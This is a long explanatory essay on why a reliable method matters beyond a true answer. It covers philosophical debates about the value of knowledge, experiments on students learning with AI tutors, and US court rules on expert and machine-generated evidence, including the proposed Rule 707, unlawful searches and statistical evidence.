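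The reply shows that having a reliable method is valuable, but it gives less reason to value the particular belief that the method produced. A driver who guessed correctly at the first fork and then found the reliable device in the glove compartment would also have a 90 percent chance of getting the rest right, while a driver who used the device at the first fork and then broke it would not. Olsson accepts that coming from a reliable process may not make the belief itself more valuable. He holds that the whole state of knowing is more valuable, because people who have just used a reliable method usually still have it.

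Goldman prefers a psychological explanation. People first value good motives because these tend to lead to good actions, but they come to value them for their own sake, and so admire a kind intention even when it achieves nothing. They may have come to value reliable methods in the same way. Goldman and Olsson accept that this doesn't happen with everything useful, since relief from a headache is no better for having come from an aspirin. Their hypothesis could explain why people think less of a lucky answer, but it doesn't show that people are right to do so. Goldman and Olsson respond that philosophers have little evidence about the value of knowledge apart from such judgments.

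### Credit for getting it right

Zagzebski's own solution is to give up the comparison with coffee. She thinks believing is more like acting, and that an act can be better or worse because of its motive. In the same way, someone who reaches a true belief out of love of truth deserves credit for it, and the belief can be better than one reached by luck.

Other philosophers explain the credit in terms of skill. An archer whose arrow hits the target because of her aim has achieved something. If one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, she has hit the target but can't take credit for it. On this view, knowledge is this kind of achievement, and achievements are worth more than lucky successes. An object's origin can also affect its value to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which is worth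 more than an exact replica.

In Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, a visitor arrives at a Chicago railway station and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. If the passer-by knows the area and answers correctly, most people would say that the visitor now knows the way, even though most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. The same is true of a clerk who reads 391 from a printed table, because other people did the multiplication. If knowledge always required personal achievement, people would know much less than they think they do.

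Skill may not be enough for knowledge either. Imagine someone driving through a district where many of the barns are only painted fronts. By chance she looks at a real one and believes it is a barn. Her eyesight worked perfectly, but she could easily have looked at a fake. Many philosophers used to say that she doesn't know it is a barn. Ordinary people seem to disagree. In one study, more than 80 percent of participants said people in such cases do know.

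The appeal to credit is most convincing where people care about the achievement itself, as in an archery competition or a mathematics exam. It gives the warehouse manager no reason to prefer one correct count of the bottles to another.

### Understanding instead of true belief

Jonathan Kvanvig concludes from the problem that philosophers should pay more attention to understanding. Understanding a subject involves grasping how its facts fit together, and someone can know each fact without grasping this. A pupil may know that 23 × 17 is 391 without seeing why the second row of the long multiplication stands for ten 23s. A pupil who sees this can work out 23 × 18 by adding another 23.

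Kvanvig thinks that understanding a subject requires mostly true beliefs about it. Catherine Elgin disagrees and points to scientific idealizations such as the ideal gas law. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it helps scientists understand how real gases behave. If Elgin is right, a false statement can sometimes contribute more to understanding than a true one.

Understanding is worth having, but this doesn't show that knowledge is better than true belief. A method can be highly reliable without giving its user any understanding, as with a pocket calculator. Someone who wants pupils to understand multiplication therefore has reason to object to the calculator even though its answers are always right.

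One could also accept the swamping argument and deny that knowledge has any extra value. Crispin Sartwell has argued that knowledge is just true belief. Goldman and Olsson think he is right about one sense of the word. If someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we would naturally count everyone who has the information, wherever they got it. But Goldman and Olsson think there is also a stronger sense of "know", in which the person who looked at the stopped clock didn't know the time.

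The view that a good method adds no value to a right answer seems reasonable for a single answer that nobody will build on, but it is much less plausible when someone will have to answer similar questions later.

### What students can do afterwards

Experiments on students who use AI models show how much the way a student reaches one answer can affect the next. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports the best-known of these experiments. It took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

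*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper, compares three groups of students who practised mathematics. One group used GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints and not answers. A control group used neither. During practice, students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group, roughly the difference between 50 marks and 60. Those who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

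A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought GPT Base was helping. The students also overestimated how much they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about 15 minutes. In their first experiment, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, and a control group worked on them without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent in the control group, and skipped more.

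That comparison was not quite fair. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying answers. In a second experiment they used a test without AI before the practice began to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, 71 percent against 77. It was still statistically significant, although the difference in skipping was not. The results also varied with how people said they had used the AI:

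| Group in the second experiment | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| Control group | – | 77% |

The groups had scored about equally well on the test before the practice, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the table doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Participants also got the same pay however many problems they solved, so some may have skipped the last problems because they no longer felt like doing fractions, not because they had become worse at them.

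The AI's instructions in these experiments included the correct solution to every problem, so asking it was an extremely reliable method. Simple reliabilism implies that the people who copied its answers knew them. They did worse afterwards because they no longer had the method, and Goldman and Olsson's reply requires, among other conditions, that the method remain available. Someone who can always consult the AI would lose less, but would still need some skill to notice its mistakes.

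Not every trial has found harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI.

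One reason for the difference may be time. Both groups of students spent about the same time on the task, but those with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing. Outside an experiment, students can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, links AI to less study time on mathematics problems and less learning from them.

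How students used the AI also seems to have mattered. Contractor and Reyes found from chat records that most users asked it to explain things or otherwise worked alongside it. The 9 percent who had it do the work for them handed in better essays than the control group in the first session, but had no such advantage a week later. This fits what Liu and colleagues found, but that 9 percent was probably fewer than ten students.

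Other results are mixed. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which randomly chosen students got access to AI earlier than others. The students with early access earned higher marks on homework, but the researchers found no significant difference on the later exam, which students took without AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test. They also cite another in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps people who already have a skill can learn from a finished draft that a beginner could only copy.

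Designing an AI tutor to give hints may not be enough if students don't engage with it. Richardson and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, a tutor that coaches students instead of giving answers. Khanmigo produced only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. In another trial, with 704 learners, telling learners how they had been using an AI assistant made them less likely to ask it for answers, and they later did better without it. Rewarding learners for using less help changed neither how often they asked for answers nor how well they did later.

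## Why do courts judge an expert's method apart from the conclusion?

When an expert tells jurors that a chemical caused a man's cancer, they usually have no way to check. The warehouse manager could check an answer by dividing 391 by 17, but jurors can't find out whether the man would have developed cancer without the chemical. They also hear only one case, so they don't get a later test like the one that could show students who copied answers from an AI model how little they had learned.

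Judges in the United States therefore examine how an expert reached a conclusion before they let the jury hear it. A method may have a track record from other cases where the right answer became known. Judges also have a constitutional reason not to rule on the conclusion, because deciding disputed facts is the jury's job. A judge may even admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other if both used reliable methods, although at least one must be wrong.

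This screening concerns *admissibility*, which is whether a court may consider the evidence at all. Jurors can still give the testimony little weight after hearing it.

### From general acceptance to reliability

In 1920 somebody shot and killed Robert Brown, a doctor in Washington, D.C. James Frye confessed, then withdrew his confession. Before the trial, the psychologist William Marston questioned Frye while measuring his blood pressure. Marston believed that telling the truth takes no effort, while the effort of lying raises systolic blood pressure. He concluded that Frye's denial was honest. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify or repeat the test in front of the jury, which convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

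In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court upheld the conviction. It held that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field before an expert can testify based on it, and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted Marston's test. In its short opinion, the court did not discuss how often the test gave the right answer. The *Frye* rule lets judges rely on people who know more than they do, but it keeps out good new methods until their field accepts them. The outcome also depends on which field the judge consults. New York and some other states still use versions of the rule.

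The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with limb defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the families sued its manufacturer. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and cell experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and new calculations from the published studies' data. The lower courts rejected this evidence, partly because nobody had published or reviewed the new calculations.

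The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, had displaced *Frye*. A judge must ask whether expert testimony has a reliable foundation and bears on the question the jury has to answer. The Court suggested several things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
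- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the focus must be "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the families' evidence was good enough. In 1995 the appeals court excluded the evidence again, noting that none of the experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before being hired to testify.

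The appeals court also considered whether the evidence could help the jury decide if the drug had probably caused the child's injury. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 babies have a certain defect when their mothers don't take the drug, and 15 in 10,000 have it when they do. About 10 of those 15 would have had the defect anyway, so the chance that the drug caused any one case is about 33 percent. That chance passes 50 percent only if the drug more than doubles the risk. A reliable study that finds a smaller increase may therefore be correct and still not show that the drug probably injured this child.

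Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that *Daubert* would require judges to become amateur scientists. A survey of 400 state judges, published by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues in 2001, gives his worry some support. Only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and about as few clearly understood error rates. Judging the method instead of the conclusion is an improvement only if judges can assess the method better.

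### Where method and conclusion meet

Four years later, the Supreme Court qualified the word "solely". Robert Joiner was an electrician who often had to put his hands into the fluid that cooled electrical transformers. Some of it contained PCBs, toxic chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. Joiner, who had smoked for about eight years, developed lung cancer at 37. His experts argued that PCBs and related chemicals had promoted the cancer.

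The experts relied on a study in which infant mice developed a different kind of cancer from Joiner's after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. They also relied on four studies of people. In one, the researchers had declined to blame PCBs for the lung cancers they found. Another found an increase too small to be statistically significant. The third concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. The people in the fourth had also been exposed to other possible causes of cancer.

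In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Court held that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's decision about expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion, and that the judge had not abused that discretion by excluding the experts in this case. It said that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a judge may find that the gap between an expert's data and opinion is too large.

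This is sensible because a conclusion can reveal a mistake in the method. If a clerk claims that long multiplication gave 4,000 for 23 × 17, the manager can tell without looking at the columns that something went wrong. But Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in part, thought Joiner's experts had used a respectable method. They had weighed all the studies together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks.

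The disagreement resembles the generality problem for reliabilism. The experts' method looks sound when described broadly, as "weighing all the evidence," but much worse when described narrowly, as "inferring the cause of a man's lung cancer from injected mice and four inconclusive studies." A judge who may choose the narrow description can reject nearly any conclusion by calling it a fault in the method, while one who has to accept the broad description can reject very little.

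The Court preferred a narrow description again in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999). In 1993 a rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out, and one passenger died in the crash. The tyre was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. Dennis Carlson, an engineer, blamed a defect in the tyre. His method was to look for four signs that the tyre had been driven with too little air, and to blame a defect if he found fewer than two. He found traces of all four but considered them too slight to count. He also could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

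The Court held that judges must screen every kind of expert testimony, including testimony that rests on experience more than science. They may use the *Daubert* questions where these help. General acceptance within a field counts for little if the whole field is unreliable, and the Court gave astrology as an example. The Court agreed that the trial judge could exclude Carlson's testimony. The issue was whether Carlson could reasonably reach his conclusion about this tyre by looking at it and feeling it, which is a narrower question than whether an expert can ever learn anything that way.

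These decisions now have a counterpart in the text of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. As Uslaner (2026) summarizes it, the judge must find it more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the court understand the evidence or find the facts;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

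An amendment in December 2023 added the words "more likely than not" to the rule. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight for the jury. Under the amended text, a judge who thinks a method has a 40 percent chance of being reliable should exclude the testimony, even if a reasonable juror might have accepted it.

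### Testing the examiner as a closed box

Some experts can't describe their method in enough detail for anyone to assess it. A firearms examiner, for example, compares the marks on two cartridge cases under a microscope and judges whether the same gun fired both. The judgment depends on training and experience rather than on a fixed number of matching marks.

In a 2016 report on forensic science, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology proposed judging such methods by their outputs. In a *black-box study*, researchers give many examiners many samples whose right answers only the researchers know, then count the mistakes. The researchers do not need to know how the examiners decide.

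The advisers found only one suitably designed study of firearms examiners, which David Baldwin and colleagues at Ames Laboratory had completed in 2014. In it, 218 examiners each made 15 comparisons between a cartridge case of unknown origin and three from a known gun. The known gun had fired the unknown case in five of the comparisons, and a different gun had fired it in the other ten.

| Examiner's answer | Same gun | Different guns |
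|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Different guns | 4 | 1,421 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

Researchers disagree about the error rate these numbers imply for comparisons between different guns, because they disagree about how to count "inconclusive" answers. Counting them as acceptable gives 22 errors in 2,178 comparisons, or 1.0 percent. The President's advisers left them out and got 22 in 1,443, or 1.5 percent. Counting them as errors gives 757 in 2,178, or 35 percent.

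Those who accept inconclusive answers say that some cartridge cases carry too few useful marks, and that an honest examiner should then decline to decide. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to rule out a gun from fine marks alone. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake, since a sample may contain enough information for a decision. They also pointed out that examiners in a study can keep their error rate down by answering "inconclusive" on hard comparisons.

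The 35 percent figure would mislead a juror who took it for the rate at which examiners link a bullet to the wrong gun. A juror who has heard an examiner say "same gun" needs to know how often examiners say this when it is true and when it is false. In this study they said it in 98.6 percent of same-gun comparisons and 1.0 percent of different-gun comparisons, so the likelihood ratio is about 98. That ratio does not depend on whether inconclusive answers count as errors. It could still be too favourable to the prosecution if examiners say "inconclusive" less readily in real cases than when they know researchers are testing them.

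A ratio of 98 is strong evidence but far from proof. If the defendant's gun were one of 1,000 pistols equally likely to have fired the cartridge, an answer of "same gun" would raise the probability that it did from 0.1 percent to only 9 percent. Examiners answered "inconclusive" about 33 times as often when the guns were different, so that answer should have counted in the defendant's favour.

Error rates also varied widely between examiners. Five of them made 20 of the 22 false matches. Those five had made only about 50 comparisons between different guns, so they were wrong about 40 percent of the time, while the other 213 were wrong in about one such comparison in a thousand. The published average error rate describes neither group well, and a jury needs to know which group the testifying examiner belongs to.

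The study also covered only one model of pistol. The President's advisers concluded that a single study, not yet published in a scientific journal, was not enough to establish the method's validity. The US Department of Justice rejected that standard in 2021, denying that black-box studies are the only way to validate such a method. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a trial judge should not have let an examiner testify, without qualifying the claim, that bullets came from a particular gun.

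### Reading the program

Defence lawyers sometimes ask for more than test results when the evidence comes from software. *Probabilistic genotyping* programs analyse samples that contain DNA from several people. They calculate how much more probable a sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if an unknown person had. Their makers usually treat the source code, the instructions programmers wrote, as a trade secret.

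In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered whether experts for Corey Pickett, a murder defendant, could examine the code of a program called TrueAllele. Prosecutors argued that validation studies had shown that the program worked. Its maker said the code had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The court ordered disclosure on condition that the experts keep the code confidential. It considered the studies an inadequate substitute for examining the code, which was the only way to show whether the program carried out its intended scientific method. A California appeals court had refused a similar request in 2015.

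The defence has a good argument if a fault is rare. Suppose a program goes wrong on a type of sample that makes up 1 in 5,000 samples. A validation study of 500 random samples has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault, but a programmer who reads the relevant lines might see it at once. Such faults occur. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in New York, ordered disclosure of the code of New York City's DNA program. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that it dropped some data from its calculations in ways that users would not necessarily notice.

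However, source code doesn't reliably show how often a program will be wrong. Its formulas may follow the textbook exactly and still work badly on degraded samples. In a 2016 murder case in upstate New York, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result on whether the defendant had contributed to a DNA sample, while a rival program, STRmix, calculated that the sample was about 300,000 times as probable if he had. Reading the code of both programs might explain the difference, but somebody would have to run both on many similar samples from known people to find out which one to trust on such samples. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and acquitted the defendant.

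The code and the tests therefore provide different information, and a court has reason to want both when a person's freedom depends on the output. A defendant who has only the tests must trust that they covered samples like the one in the case.

### Rule 901(b)(9) and accurate results

The federal rules also require a party to *authenticate* an item of evidence before a jury sees it, which means giving some reason to think that the item is what the party says it is. For something like an X-ray or a computer printout, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result".

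This rule sets a low standard of proof, although it sounds like a test of reliability. The judge only has to find enough evidence for a reasonable jury to conclude that the process is accurate. Under Rule 702, the judge must be personally persuaded that the process is more likely than not reliable. A technician's statement that a program is working normally and has given sensible answers before might satisfy the first rule but would usually not satisfy Rule 702.

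According to Furman, machine-generated evidence that meets Rule 702 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but the reverse is not true. The difference matters most when nobody calls an expert, because it is then unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

### Machine evidence without an expert

Furman gives the example of a facial recognition match that reaches the jury through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. A party might also submit a program's output under Rule 902(13) with a written certificate and no witness. If a human expert had compared the two faces, Rule 702 would clearly have applied.

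The law professor Jeffrey Bellin considers this a real gap. He writes in an abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. He would fill the gap with the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements that people made outside court. Furman's committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies, because its purpose is to let the other side cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

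The committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules, proposed a new Rule 707 instead. It would apply Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee's parent body, the Standing Committee, approved the proposal for public comment on 10 June 2025 (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025), and the judiciary published it that August. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

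Supporters thought the need was urgent. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee itself appealed to consistency, arguing that a party should not be able to avoid the reliability tests by presenting the output without an expert.

The Justice Department replied that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman reports that a few commenters also saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait to see how AI develops.

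Other critics accepted the problem but disliked the solution. Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its January hearing argued that the committee should write standards for machines rather than leave every reader to adapt terms designed for human experts. Furman sees a drawback in separate standards, because the same output might have to pass different tests depending on whether an expert presented it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) applauded the rule's goals but thought its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, since lawyers could well read a rule about evidence "without an expert" as making the expert optional.

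In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal, and Furman reported this to the Standing Committee for its June meeting. The committee had rewritten the draft to meet some of the criticism. The new version covered "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and required notice to the other side. It also "ordinarily" required an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced its output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party might still present that output to the jury without the expert, so the draft suggested that judges warn jurors against assuming that a machine is right.

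The draft also covers systems whose workings nobody can explain. In most cases, the court should find that the party has not shown such a system to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. As with firearms examiners, a measured error rate substitutes for an account of the process. This reasoning has the same weakness here, which the draft partly addresses with questions about whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether independent people ran them, and whether the other side could examine the system.

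The definition of AI may be harder to fix. The new draft borrows a 2020 statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this includes a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee had the same difficulty separating AI from ordinary software when it met in Boston on 15 October 2026 to hear from technical and legal experts.

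The Boston meeting left the proposal unresolved. Baker Botts, a law firm, described the committee as apparently split. On 3 November, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, it will not take effect soon; in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date more than three years away. Until then, a judge who wants to keep out an unexplained match from a witness who only pressed the button must rely on a broad reading of Rule 702 or on other existing rules.

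### Borrowing the rule outside court

The courts' approach also works well for some decisions outside court about whether to listen to an expert. A patient can't check a radiologist's reading of a scan, but the clinic can compare its past readings with the results of biopsies and later examinations. It then makes more sense for the patient to ask about the clinic's error rate than to argue about the scan.

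If the conclusion is easy to check, however, as with a computer-checked proof, there is much less need to screen the method first.

Courts also need a stricter filter than most people do because lawyers choose which experts the jury hears. Suppose experts using a certain method wrongly blame a harmless chemical 5 percent of the time, and a lawyer consults ten of them who make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one will blame the chemical is about 40 percent, and the jury may hear only from that one. A patient who picks a radiologist before anyone has read the scan avoids this problem, unless she keeps asking for new opinions until somebody gives her good news.

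A judge must also either admit an opinion or exclude it, whereas someone reasoning alone can give it a little weight. If a claim starts at a probability of 50 percent, an expert opinion with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise it to 60 percent. A court might exclude that opinion for fear that jurors would treat it as near proof, but someone who knows how weak it is can use it safely.

The approach is hardest to apply when a method has no measurable error rate. A geologist who predicts that a store for nuclear waste will stay sealed for 10,000 years has no record of earlier predictions over that period. Parts of the method do have records, such as tests of how fast a metal corrodes in salt water. But no experiment can test the extrapolation from a few decades of measurements to 10,000 years, so a reader has to judge whether the data support an extrapolation that large, much as the judge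 in Joiner's case did.

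## Why do courts exclude evidence that may be true?

Judges exclude expert testimony that fails the *Daubert* test because it is too likely to be wrong. They also exclude some evidence that nobody doubts. If police break into a warehouse without a warrant and find bales of marijuana, the bales are just as strong evidence of drug dealing as they would have been with a warrant. A judge may still exclude them, but not because they would mislead the jury.

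Forced confessions are different because people sometimes confess falsely to make the questioning stop, so the way police got the confession also affects how much anyone should believe it.

### Unlawful searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches but sets no penalty for them, so courts created the *exclusionary rule*, which generally stops prosecutors from proving guilt with evidence that police obtained unlawfully. The Supreme Court applied it to federal searches in *Weeks v. United States* (1914) and extended it to state courts in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). The rule also covers further evidence that the unlawful conduct leads to, known as the "fruit of the poisonous tree". If officers unlawfully seize a diary and learn from it where a gun is buried, the gun may be inadmissible too.

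The rule's main purpose is to deter police from searching unlawfully. Police usually search for evidence to use at trial, so they have less reason to search unlawfully if they can't use what they find. Deterrence also explains some of the rule's limits. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court admitted evidence that officers had found while reasonably relying on a warrant that later proved invalid. The officers thought they were obeying the law, so excluding the evidence would have done little to deter other officers in their position.

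In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether to exclude evidence that police would have found anyway. The case involved unlawful questioning rather than an unlawful search, but the same rule applied. Ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared from a YMCA in Des Moines, Iowa, on 24 December 1968. Two days later, Robert Williams surrendered in Davenport, 160 miles away. Police promised his lawyers that they wouldn't question him on the drive back to Des Moines. During the drive, a detective urged him to help the girl's parents give her a Christian burial, and Williams led the officers to her body.

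The Court had already ruled that this violated Williams's right to a lawyer, so he got a second trial. Prosecutors left out his statements but used the body and its condition as evidence. Two hundred volunteers had been looking for the girl that day, and they stopped only because Williams seemed ready to cooperate. The nearest team was then two and a half miles from the body, which lay beside a culvert, and the searchers had been told to check culverts. According to testimony, they would have needed another three to five hours to find the body. The Court held that prosecutors can use such evidence if they show that police would, more likely than not, have found it lawfully, an exception called *inevitable discovery*.

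The *independent source* exception applies only if someone actually obtained the evidence by a lawful route. In April 1983, federal agents watched suspects drive two vehicles in and out of a warehouse in South Boston. Other agents lawfully stopped the vehicles and found marijuana. Agents then forced their way into the warehouse, saw bales wrapped in burlap, and left without touching them. About eight hours later, they obtained a warrant without telling the magistrate about the break-in and seized 270 bales.

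In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the bales were admissible if the search with the warrant was "genuinely independent" of the break-in. The search was not independent if what the agents saw during the break-in prompted them to seek the warrant, or if information from the break-in affected the magistrate's decision to issue it. The lower courts had not properly settled this, so the Court sent the case back.

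Williams's case would have failed that test, because nobody completed the lawful search and his own words led police to the body. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Nix*, accepted that an unfinished search could count, but wanted stronger proof of what it would have found. *Murray* still requires some guesswork. The second search took place, but a judge has to decide whether the agents would have applied for a warrant if they had not broken in.

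Justice Thurgood Marshall thought that *Murray* would encourage officers to break in first. Suppose officers have good enough grounds to search ten warehouses, six of which contain drugs. Officers who obey the law apply for ten warrants. Officers who break in first apply for only six, and they lose a case only if a judge doesn't believe they would have applied even without breaking in. Marshall pointed out that the officers' own testimony is usually the only direct evidence of what they intended. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that an officer with good grounds would be foolish to risk losing everything in the building as evidence. They disagreed about a factual question, how often judges disbelieve the police, and neither gave figures.

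### When the guilty go free

The best-known objection to the exclusionary rule comes from Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, who complained in 1926 that the criminal goes free "because the constable has blundered". A murderer may escape punishment because the jury never sees proof of his guilt. The public then suffers for the officer's mistake, and the officer may go unpunished. The rule also does little for innocent people, because when the police search their homes and find nothing, there is no evidence to exclude.

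One reply is that if the police had obeyed the law, they would often never have found the evidence, and the guilty would have gone free anyway. On this view, the guilty go free because of the limits on searching, and the exclusionary rule only makes those limits effective. The two exceptions fit this reply well because they let prosecutors keep any evidence they would have had without the violation.

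But exclusion may be too weak to deter the police if it merely puts them back where they would have been, just as a thief has little to lose if his only penalty is to return what he stole. The majority in *Nix* answered that officers can rarely tell in advance whether they would find the evidence lawfully anyway. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, added that prosecutors have to prove that the police would have done so, and bear the risk of falling short.

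Stevens also disputed how the majority had weighed the harms. The detective could have waited about an hour until the car reached Des Moines, where Williams's lawyer probably meant to learn where the body was and tell the police. Because the detective didn't wait, Iowa was still defending the conviction 15 years later. Stevens's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that unlawful shortcuts help convict the guilty, but it doesn't show that excluding evidence is the best way to prevent those shortcuts.

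### The gatecrashers

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case in which nobody broke a rule to get the evidence. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one spectator, and no ticket stub, witness or photograph shows whether he paid. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. There is a 50.1 percent chance that this spectator didn't pay, yet most people would not hold him liable.

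The organiser could bring the same case against everyone. If tickets cost $10, winning against all 1,000 spectators would bring in $10,000 for unpaid tickets worth $5,010. It would also produce 499 wrong verdicts, two fewer than if the organiser lost every case. A court that cared only about the number of mistakes would therefore find against all of them.

This seems wrong even when the margin is wide. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) use a version in which only ten of the thousand paid, so each spectator is 99 percent likely to be a gatecrasher. They also compare two claims against a bus company. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70 percent of the time says that a Blue Bus caused an accident. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but the Blue Bus Company runs 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts readily rely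 on the witness but usually not on the market share, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have blamed Blue Bus, and the court would not have found against it. The market share would have been 70 percent either way. Similarly, if one of the 990 gatecrashers had bought a ticket, 989 others would still have got in free, and a court relying on the numbers would still have found against him. (Cohen's own figures are too finely balanced to show this. If one of his 501 gatecrashers had paid, the chance would have been exactly 50 percent and the claim would have failed.)

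The same difference appears outside court. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be nearly certain she has lost, but most people would say she doesn't know it until she reads the result. Reading it in a newspaper may make her no more certain than the odds did, because the newspaper can misprint the winning number. But if she had won, the newspaper would probably have printed her number, while the odds would have been the same.

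Insensitive evidence can still be useful. The 99 percent figure would have been much the same whether or not a particular spectator paid, but unlike the copied stock sheet, it gives the court an initial estimate of how likely he is to have paid, before it hears anything about him.

### Why a court might care

Sensitivity may explain why people hesitate to say they know something from statistics alone, but Enoch and colleagues deny that this hesitation justifies a legal rule. They ask which of two legal systems a parent would choose for their children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while the other doesn't require such evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be "knowledge fetishism", since an innocent person who is convicted is no better off because the evidence was of a kind that can support knowledge.

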